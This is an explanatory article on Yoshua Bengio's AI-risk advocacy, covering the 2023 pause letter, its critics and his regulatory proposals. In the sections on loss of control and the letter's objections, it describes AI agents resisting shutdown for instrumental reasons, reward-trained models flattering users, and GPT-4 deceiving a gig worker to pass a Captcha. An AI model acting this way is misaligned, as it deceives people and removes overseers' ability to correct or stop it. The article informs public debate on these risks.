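# Yoshua Bengio on governing AI risk, from the 2023 pause letter to international coordination, safety testing and Scientist AI

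## Who is Yoshua Bengio, and why did he begin to warn about AI?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. For most of his career he worked on making AI more capable. Since 2023 he has argued that the most powerful systems could cause a catastrophe. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training such systems. He has since worked mostly on international agreements, independent safety assessment and his own AI design, Scientist AI.

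Deep learning uses artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units and loosely inspired by the brain. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections over many examples until the network can do a task well, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence, without anyone writing down rules for it. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun worked on such networks for decades while much of their profession regarded the subject as a kind of dark magic, according to Dan Bilefsky's New York Times profile *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019). The three, whom the press often calls the "godfathers" of AI, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Bengio also worked on "attention", a way for a network to weigh which parts of its input matter most at each step, which contributed to the Transformer, the type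 of network inside ChatGPT and its rivals. He is the most cited living scientist, as CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) noted.

Bengio's parents were Sephardic Jews from Casablanca who had emigrated to Paris, and the family moved to Montreal when he was 12. He earned his doctorate at McGill University in 1991, did postdoctoral work at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. The institute he founded there, now called Mila, helped make the city a centre of AI research. Bengio stayed at the university while Hinton went to Google and LeCun to Facebook, though he also co-founded a software company, Element AI.

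Bengio worked on AI policy well before 2023. He helped draft the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that his concerns during this earlier work were discrimination by race and gender, AI-enabled weapons, and the concentration of power in too few hands.

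His current roles reflect the later worry. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-mandated scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI. He and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first findings UN News (2026) covered in July. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI.

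### The ideas his warnings depend on

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in March 2023 but is far from it now. Companies train such systems in two stages, which Bengio describes for a general reader in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). In pretraining, the network learns to imitate a huge body of human writing, images and video. The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which a procedure makes well-scored behaviour more likely and badly scored behaviour less likely. Developers use it to get the model to reason before it answers, carry out tasks with software tools, and behave in ways that human raters like.

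An *agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions in pursuit of goals. A system that opens an airline's website and buys a ticket is more of an agent than a chatbot that explains how to book a flight. Bengio told the senators that little already separated the two in 2023, when a program called AutoGPT could turn a question-answering model into a system that acted on the internet with no person involved.

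*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio explained it to the senators by comparing an AI system's goals to contracts. No contract can list every circumstance, so a supplier can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Anyone who sets a goal for an AI system faces the same problem. In an everyday example, human raters often prefer answers that tell them what they want to hear, so a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter and may then confirm a user's false belief.

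The graver case is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio's argument for taking it seriously starts from an agent with any goal. The agent cannot reach that goal if someone switches it off, so staying in operation is useful to it even though nobody asked for that. Researchers call this an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve another goal. If the goal its developers gave it is slightly wrong, they will want to stop the agent and repair the mistake, but stopping it would keep it from reaching the goal it has. Developers can stop a weak system and patch the loophole after the damage is done, but with a system much more capable than they are, they may get few attempts or only one. The argument does not require the AI to be conscious, and Bengio says that an AI "seeks" things only in the sense that a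 plant seeks sunlight.

*Superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would make the conflict so unequal. Bengio expects it to follow once AI works on the same principles as human intelligence. His reason, which he takes from Hinton, is that computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned with one another at enormous speed, whereas human speech carries about 39 bits per second.

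In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Terrorists, for example, could use AI to design a pathogen. A small group could use AI for surveillance, persuasion and weapons, and build a dictatorship that would be much harder to remove than those of the twentieth century. A perfectly obedient AI would do nothing to prevent misuse or dictatorship, and might contribute to both. In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he now thinks concentration of power is probably more likely than loss of control, because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control.

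### What he thought before 2023

Ten years before ChatGPT, AI risk did not seem pressing to Bengio. In 2012 he said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, and added "ask me again in 10 years", according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). In an interview from about January 2016, excerpted in the forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he thought people should discuss AI risks but worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about "computers taking over the world". He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly and in narrow ways. A doctoral student from his lab commented under the post that Bengio had already become more concerned.

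Wiblin also raised a remark Bengio had made in 2019, describing it as a claim that worries about loss of control were "completely delusional and fantastical". Bengio replied that he had not used those words, and Wiblin corrected himself, saying that the word was "ridiculous" and that perhaps it applied only to the "Terminator scenario". The New York Times article supports the correction. In it, Bengio dismissed as ridiculous the idea that a machine with human emotions would turn on its creator, which he attributed to people projecting their own psychology onto machines. He also supported regulation of AI and an international treaty against killer robots.

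His account of what he meant matches the newspaper's report less closely. He told Wiblin that the film's time travel was ridiculous, that the robots did not exist, and that he took this attitude mainly because he believed the danger was very far off, long after society would have enjoyed the benefits. The newspaper printed his point about egos and emotions, but nothing from him about time travel or how far off the danger was. The point about egos and emotions does not answer the argument about instrumental goals, which does not depend on an AI having emotions.

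Bengio knew that argument by the end of 2019. He had read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. That year he also took part in a public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, which began with an article by LeCun telling readers not to fear the Terminator. Russell gave the example of a robot whose goal of fetching coffee is enough to make it resist being switched off, even without hatred or a survival instinct. In the excerpt on the French site Parlons Futur, Bengio asks LeCun to respond to Russell's point.

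In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, his fullest account of these years, Bengio writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so safety mechanisms would be hard to design in advance. He was glad that some people were studying the problem, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason.

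### How ChatGPT changed his estimate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio's reaction was "visceral", TIME magazine reported the following year, and he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. By his own account, he first looked for the system's failures, and the ones he found reassured him that machine reasoning was still a long way off. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. It was more or less passing the Turing test, meaning that a person could not tell from a text conversation that it was a machine. Then GPT-4 arrived and was visibly better at reasoning. He thought its designers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mostly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data.

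Bengio had another reason to revise his estimates of when AI would reach human level, though outsiders could not check it. For more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that might give them the reasoning they lacked. If scale alone had brought AI this far, and he or someone else was close to adding that reasoning, his earlier estimates could no longer be right.

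In July 2023 Bengio told the Senate that he had once expected human-level AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks, in a few decades to a century, but now expected it within a few years to a couple of decades. His August 2023 blog post gives a more exact range of 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence. In September 2025 he gave the Security Council a range of 5 to 10 years for AI to surpass people at most cognitive tasks, according to the United Nations meeting record, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. That would mean 2030 to 2035, with the early end two years later than in his 2023 blog post and the late end eight years earlier.

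Bengio's alarm rests on two beliefs. One is that human-level AI could arrive sooner than he had thought. The other, which he reached in 2023 when he began to read more AI safety research, is that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He needs both to be alarmed, because there would be time to solve the control problem if human-level AI were a century away, and the timing would hardly matter if the problem were easy. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun, like Hinton and himself, had brought his estimate forward, but LeCun did not share the second belief. He called the idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control "just preposterously ridiculous", as Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reported.

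### His own explanation, and how far to trust it

Bengio had known the arguments for years before he began to warn about AI in 2023, and he gives a psychological explanation for the delay. In the August 2023 post, he wrote that researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, so they brush aside the thought that the work might be destructive or find comfort in reassuring arguments. He told Wiblin much the same in 2026, saying that "you want to feel good about your work" and that money had nothing to do with it. He was harsher that October in an open letter to employees of AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), where he called it "motivated reasoning" and said he had believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing the work he loved.

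He says another emotion broke the habit. He cites a Buddhist idea that reason alone is too weak to overcome a feeling that leads a person astray, and that only another feeling can counter it. For him, that feeling was love for his children and for a grandson who was 20 months old in August 2023. After ChatGPT, he could not live with carrying on as before.

Some of Bengio's account can be checked against what he wrote at the time. He told Wiblin that he had hoped someone would find an answer to reassure him, and in June 2023 he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would like to be convinced there was no need to worry. The interviews of 2012 and 2016 fit his claim that human-level AI had seemed remote. His account is also somewhat more credible because it is unflattering, since few scientists volunteer that they ignored a danger in their own field.

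His account of his motives is harder to accept. In 2023 he wrote that he had believed the arguments for a distant danger; by 2026 he said he had been "hiding behind" that belief. Both may be true, but the second is a judgement made in hindsight by a man who now thinks the belief was wrong, and no document from 2019 could confirm it. Love for his family doesn't explain the timing either. His two children were already grown in 2019, and his grandson was born about a year before ChatGPT came out. The machines' capability was the new fact in the winter of 2022–23. Emotion may explain why he acted on it when others with the same evidence and children of their own did not, though he admits he doesn't know why emotion moves some people to act and not others.

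None of this bears on whether he is right. Wiblin objected in the interview that people on the other side can just as easily say that safety researchers have read too much science fiction or want to feel important, and said he finds such explanations frustrating when they are aimed at him. Bengio agreed that the arguments have to be answered one by one. He had conceded in 2023 that biases probably still affected his own thinking, and his incentives have changed since then. He now runs an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being real, and Canada and Germany awarded it $300 million in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). If a wish to feel good about his work could mislead him before 2023, it could also mislead him now, which is a reason to examine his arguments and proposals on their merits.

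### Main texts and dates

- March 2023: open letter asking for a pause (signatory)
- April and May 2023: blog posts on AI risk
- 24 June 2023: *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*
- 25 July 2023: testimony to the US Senate subcommittee
- 12 August 2023: *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*
- January 2025: first *International AI Safety Report* (chair)
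- February 2025: *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (with colleagues)
- 8 April 2025: TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*
- 24 September 2025: first of the two Security Council statements cited above
- 16 April 2026: interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours (date of recording)
- Mid-2026: preliminary report of the UN scientific panel, which he and Ressa presented at a United Nations briefing
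- 11 September 2026: *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*
- 23 September 2026: speech at the UN Security Council
- 8 October 2026: open letter to employees of frontier AI companies

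## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and why did he sign it?

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on 29 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

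Those signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Valérie Pisano, the chief executive of Bengio's institute, Mila. Pranksters also added fake signatures, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development is getting blasted by the very researchers it cites*. The Future of Life Institute then began checking each name, and its count eventually reached 31,810.

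### The letter, clause by clause

The main request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is that all AI labs immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Products already on the market could stay there, and developers could keep improving them. The pause would not have affected most AI companies and researchers, since very few organisations could train such a system.

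The letter does not define "more powerful", as Kahn (2023) pointed out on the first day in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later the Future of Life Institute suggested using compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a system, as a stand-in for its power. A pause could then cover every training run above some threshold, which the institute did not name.

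The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but the letter does not explain how anyone would verify it. It comes closest in a later request for tracking large pools of computing power, but governments would first have had to set up a system to do that. If the companies could not agree on a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter does not specify which governments, under what law or for how long.

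The signatories wanted the time for two jobs. AI labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit how well the labs followed them. Developers would also help policymakers to build up the governance of AI much faster. The list of what this should include is long:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large computing facilities
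- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's footnote claims "ample legal precedent" for this very demanding standard, but the example it cites is weaker. Under the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A car can meet that standard, but nobody would call cars safe beyond a reasonable doubt, since they kill people every day.

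The public argument about the letter was mostly over the six-month pause, but the letter also made a more radical request that had no time limit. It said developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the systems will do good and that people can manage the dangers. This puts the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a system is safe before they build it. Under this condition, training would have stayed stopped after six months if nobody had gained that confidence.

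### Why Bengio signed

Bengio gave his reasons in an April 2023 blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wanted to alert the public that AI development was accelerating at the expense of caution and ethics, and he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. ChatGPT had since made competition between companies far more intense, and he feared that they would drop the habits of openness they had built over a decade of AI research. Less careful companies now had an advantage, so he suspected that many people inside these companies hoped for rules that would bind everyone equally.

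He put most stress on the dangers of how people might use AI. Someone could manipulate voters with machines that could now pass for human in conversation, and powerful AI could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He thought the risk of AI systems doing harm despite their programmers' intentions was longer-term and harder to predict, but also worth studying. He wrote that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and that such a claim would be "technically wrong". He was right about GPT-4, but his description is milder than the letter, which asks whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

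Bengio thought the hope of persuading the companies was "slim", but that it was worth starting a discussion that included all of society. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them early signatories, and interviewed 21 of the 37 who replied. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line". Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies some cover for being cautious. The sample is small, and the two students wrote the paper for a course at MIT, but Bengio's post fits the pattern they found.

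This attitude weakened the letter's demand for an immediate stop. Many signatories, including one the institute had consulted on the drafting, saw the letter mainly as a way to get attention, so an AI company could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone expected it to comply.

In his post, Bengio rejected the idea of stopping all AI development but called it obvious that society must accept "a certain slowdown in technological progress" for the sake of safety. He thought computers deserved strict regulation similar to that for chemicals, aircraft, drugs and cars. He also wanted governments to fund AI systems designed for medical research or for fighting climate change. Private companies neglect such systems, and he thought people were far less likely to misuse them than a general-purpose system such as GPT-4.

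He was already asking for international treaties. He wrote that countries had regulated nuclear weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement on AI. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* reports that he had made the same comparison at a press conference with the institute just after the letter came out. The comparison is hopeful, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, 25 years after the first bombs, and several countries have built nuclear weapons outside it. The post also doesn't describe what an AI treaty would forbid or how inspectors would check compliance, which he took up in later proposals.

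Bengio also wrote in the post that he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written about existential risks. *Longtermism* is the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe hold this view, and critics associated the institute with it. Bengio argued that a risk should count according to its size and probability, and that the further off it is, the less certain anyone can be about it. He considered harm to people alive today much more tangible and did not want to set it aside.

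### The objections and the replies

Few supporters or critics of the letter argued that six months was long enough. Bengio told the press conference that it was "not going to be enough" to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere". In his post he compared the pause to climate policy, where efforts also look inadequate but each step still reduces the damage. The Future of Life Institute agreed that its governance measures would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

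The climate comparison is limited because burning less coal this year does some good even if nobody does anything next year, while a pause that ends without new rules leaves the same companies in the same race six months later. The value of the pause therefore depended on how much governments and companies would get done during it. The institute also had a reason to keep the pause short. When people worried that other countries would overtake the United States, it replied that six months was too little time to catch up, which it could not have said about a pause long enough to finish its own list.

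Other critics called the letter alarmist. The computational linguist Emily Bender said it fed the hype about AI that it claimed to oppose. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed and predicted that it would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. Kahn reported that Narayanan told his Twitter readers to worry instead about existing models, which companies were connecting to the internet and whose mistakes could injure people or cost them money. Bengio replied that nobody, including the people who built these systems, could be absolutely certain that no one would use them in a catastrophic way.

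That reply is weak, since nobody can be absolutely certain of this about any powerful technology. The Future of Life Institute did better by giving examples. In 2022 researchers had shown that an AI model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead, and OpenAI itself had documented how GPT-4 could trick a gig worker into solving a Captcha, a test meant to keep bots out. The institute admitted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match the best people at almost any task. Later systems have far surpassed GPT-4, so its warning about the pace of progress has held up better than the charge of hype, though this does not settle how dangerous those systems are.

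The practical objection was that nobody could enforce a pause. Andrew Ng, another pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He saw no realistic way to carry it out without governments, and he thought it was bad policy for them to halt a technology they did not understand. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The institute thought that a public promise by all of them would relieve the pressure. But such a promise helps only if each company can see that its rivals are keeping it, and the letter included no way to check this.

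The letter didn't define its threshold, which made this worse, and people who agreed on little else complained about it. Margaret Mitchell, who had led ethical AI research at Google, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

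Tegmark had a more concrete answer by September, when he spoke to Albergotti (2023) for *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. Governments could require chip makers to know who their big customers are, since very few companies make the chips that large AI systems need. The data centres that house these chips also use so much power that they can be spotted from space. He called the problem of China "overhyped", arguing that the Communist Party would not want a Chinese company to build something that could overthrow it. But he also pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI as powerful as GPT-4 could one day need far less hardware, in which case tracking chips would no longer work.

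The angriest response came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The first source in the letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Bender, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and a fourth colleague. Its title compares such models to parrots that string words together by probability, without understanding them. The paper's listed authors replied jointly through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* argues that "so-called AI" is already causing harm through what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should therefore work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A passage that Axbom (2023) quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* describes the Future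 of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, as a longtermist organisation with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported further complaints. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, said AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen the risks of climate change or nuclear war. Tegmark replied that short-term and long-term risks both mattered, and that a citation meant only that the source supported one sentence.

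The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. The letter asks for audits, liability and the labelling of synthetic material, which would serve transparency and accountability, though it doesn't mention exploitative labour. Bender listed concentrated power and damage to the information ecosystem among the real risks, and Bengio gave both as reasons for signing in his post. They disagreed about future systems. Holding people to account is the right remedy if AI only does harm when someone builds or uses it badly. But Bengio thought a more capable system could possibly do serious harm that nobody intended, in which case it might be too late to hold anyone to account afterwards.

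Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about superintelligence for some two decades, did not sign the letter because he thought it was "asking for too little". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, written for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that the moratorium "would be better than no moratorium", but he was more worried about what comes after AI reaches human level. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he argued that people would not survive a failure with superhuman AI, so they would have to succeed on the first critical try, and no one had a plan for that. Bengio makes a similar point in his own argument about loss of control, that developers may get only one attempt. He still signed the letter, as did Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded.

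### What followed

No laboratory paused in response. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, and on 16 May he told a Senate hearing that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). This was roughly what the letter had requested of OpenAI, but Altman had criticised the letter and was describing plans that the company could change at any time and outsiders could not check. Google, meanwhile, was developing its next large model, Gemini.

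On 30 May, Bengio signed a second public statement, a single sentence written by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority on a level with "pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio's name came second on the list, after Geoffrey Hinton's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted.

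Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the pause letter, which Altman had faulted for lacking nuance. The statement did not ask anyone to stop, slow down or submit to an audit, so the head of an AI company could sign it without changing the company's work. The Center for AI Safety wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and the executives' names served that purpose better than a demand they would have refused.

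In his April post, Bengio had put disinformation and concentrated power first and kept his distance from much of the writing on existential risk. Seven or eight weeks later, with his second signature, he publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. The two positions are compatible, because he had said in April that a risk should count by its size as well as its probability. But his emphasis had clearly shifted, during a spring when, by his own account, he was still adjusting to ChatGPT.

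When the six months ended in September, the work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, since many had kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. By that measure he considered the letter an overwhelming success, although he still thought a pause was needed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now placed his hopes in Britain's November summit on AI safety, and spoke of "slowing down" AI, whereas the letter had demanded a halt.

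Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Inflection was building advanced AI itself, so he had an interest in the matter. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and pointed out that no new laws had passed. His statement appears with those of several other signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023).

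The institute pointed to US Senate hearings, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and polls in which Americans favoured a slowdown. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. Politicians and voters had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 that year, and the EU had begun work on its law before either existed. The institute now asked governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems and license their release only after developers had proved them safe. It no longer led with a six-month pause.

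In his three-sentence contribution to the same collection, Bengio called the "groundswell of alarm" over unregulated AI development "the correct reaction". He praised governments and lawmakers for their openness to dialogue and urged them to keep acting quickly, but did not mention the pause.

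## What rules and international agreements does he propose?

Two months before the pause letter's six months ran out, Bengio gave the US Senate a far more detailed programme than the letter's. He listed a dozen measures and also asked for a UN agency and partly classified research on defences against dangerous AI. Most of what he has proposed since was already in that programme in some form. His later proposals are shorter and would require more proof from developers.

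### The programme he gave the Senate

In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio argued that an AI system can do major harm only under certain conditions, which he grouped into four factors that governments can influence. Most of the measures he proposed mainly address one factor, though he did not sort them this way himself.

| Factor | What it covers | Measures he listed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or modify a powerful system, and under what supervision | Licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems; no source code or trained advanced models for anyone without a licence |
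| Misalignment | Whether the system does what its operators and society intend | Safety documents that auditors can check, written before training, before deployment and afterwards; strict rules or bans on training methods that may produce unintended goals |
| Intellectual power | How well the system understands the world and plans, given its algorithms, computing power and data | Registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of compute; records of training data; ethics boards in labs that could bring rapid advances |
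| Scope of actions | What the system can affect, directly or through people | Limits on what capable systems may do online; screening for dangerous requests; labels on AI-generated content; controls on biotechnology companies |

The scheme is useful because a government does not have to succeed on every factor. Even if nobody can reliably align a system, a regulator can still limit who uses it, how powerful it is and what it can reach.

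Some items on the list would have much larger effects than their brief wording suggests. Bengio gave reinforcement learning as his example of a method that may lead an AI to develop goals of its own, and he wanted strict requirements or a ban for highly advanced systems until there was clear evidence of their safety. Since frontier companies rely on that method, a ban today would stop them from building AI in the usual way. He also wanted every social media and email account to belong to a person who had registered face to face with an ID. That would make it harder for AI systems to take over large numbers of accounts. It would also end anonymous accounts, which dissidents need, so it fits awkwardly in a programme partly meant to protect democracy.

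Bengio wanted national regulators to enforce most of his programme through mandatory standards, independent audits and criminal law against systems with dangerous capabilities. He wanted governments to scrutinise AI more closely than medicines, transport or nuclear power. Countries would agree on minimum standards and impose commercial barriers on those that ignored them. He also asked for a treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would standardise rules on access, safety, fairness and cyber defence worldwide.

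Bengio wanted the law to set broad objectives and regulators to fill in the details, so that the rules could keep up with the technology. His example was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Even a flexible law has to pass first, though, and the bill died in January 2025.

The most unusual part of the programme is a network of secure laboratories. Bengio wanted governments to start funding research on countermeasures immediately, in case a criminal or an uncontrolled AI got past the rules. In a later article for the Harvard Data Science Review, he described these countermeasures as aligned AI systems, designed through classified research, that could protect people from bad actors and dangerous AI. Laboratories in several countries would share the work under multilateral oversight. He thought a network of independent teams would be more efficient and robust than one central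 institute. Neutral organisations, ideally outside both business and government, would run the laboratories.

A serious problem with this plan is that an AI able to defeat a dangerous AI would probably have to be about as capable, so the laboratories would be building the kind of system that the rest of the programme restricts. Classified work also needs a government to decide who may see it, which is hard to reconcile with independence from governments. Every extra site is another place from which someone could steal a model. Bengio recognised the danger of an arms race and proposed multilateral oversight to address it, but he didn't say which countries would do the overseeing or what would happen when they disagreed.

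### Why developers should carry the burden of proof

Bengio's case for making developers prove safety starts from the disagreement among experts. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the Journal of Democracy, he took his and Hinton's disagreement with LeCun as a sign of great uncertainty about a question with very high stakes. He had made the same point to the senators by quoting the journalist Kelsey Piper, who argued that nobody would let a plane take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely.

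In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argued that rational decision-making under uncertainty about AI risk leads to the precautionary principle, under which people should act to prevent a grave harm even before they are sure it will happen. The principle settles less than he suggests, since delay can also do grave harm if AI would have found a treatment sooner. His case is stronger if it rests on what people can undo. They can build a system next year if they decline to build it this year, but they may be unable to recover from a catastrophe.

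Some critics call this a Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs every other consideration, but Bengio rejected the comparison in the same post. He told Wiblin in 2026 that even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong was unacceptable to him, and 1% is not tiny. No regulator would certify an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing. The critics would have to show that the true probability is far lower, and experts disagree about that too.

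In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty colleagues proposed that developers make a "safety case", a structured argument that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. Governments would decide in advance which restrictions take effect when AI reaches a given dangerous capability, so that lawmakers would not need to guess how fast it will advance. The group also wanted governments to be ready to license development or halt it, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

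That year Bengio also backed a bill that would have made part of this law. California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the kind of definition the pause letter lacked. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue them. They would not have needed a licence or anyone's approval before release, so the bill was much weaker than what Bengio had asked the US Senate for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

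Defenders of open models raised a different objection, which applies to much of Bengio's programme. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot supervise strangers who alter the model, so liability for what they do could make releasing it too risky. In 2023 LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which argued that public scrutiny makes AI safer and that tight control by a few companies is itself dangerous.

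Bengio shares the fear of concentrated power, and warned in his Senate testimony that a few licensed corporations could gain too much of it. He wanted to require a substantial share of licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-interest goals. But he also considers it dangerous to open-source powerful systems. He has the better argument for the most capable ones because, although outsiders may find a flaw in an open model, nobody can recall its copies. His argument is weaker for smaller systems, because a licence that covered university laboratories would concentrate power without making anyone much safer.

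### Red lines and a "global public good"

In September 2025 Bengio signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Unlike a licence, which a developer can earn by showing that a system is safe, a red line forbids something outright, whatever the evidence. The signatories want the lines to be verifiable, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" and the same thresholds for every provider of advanced AI. They did not say in the call what the limits should be or who would enforce them.

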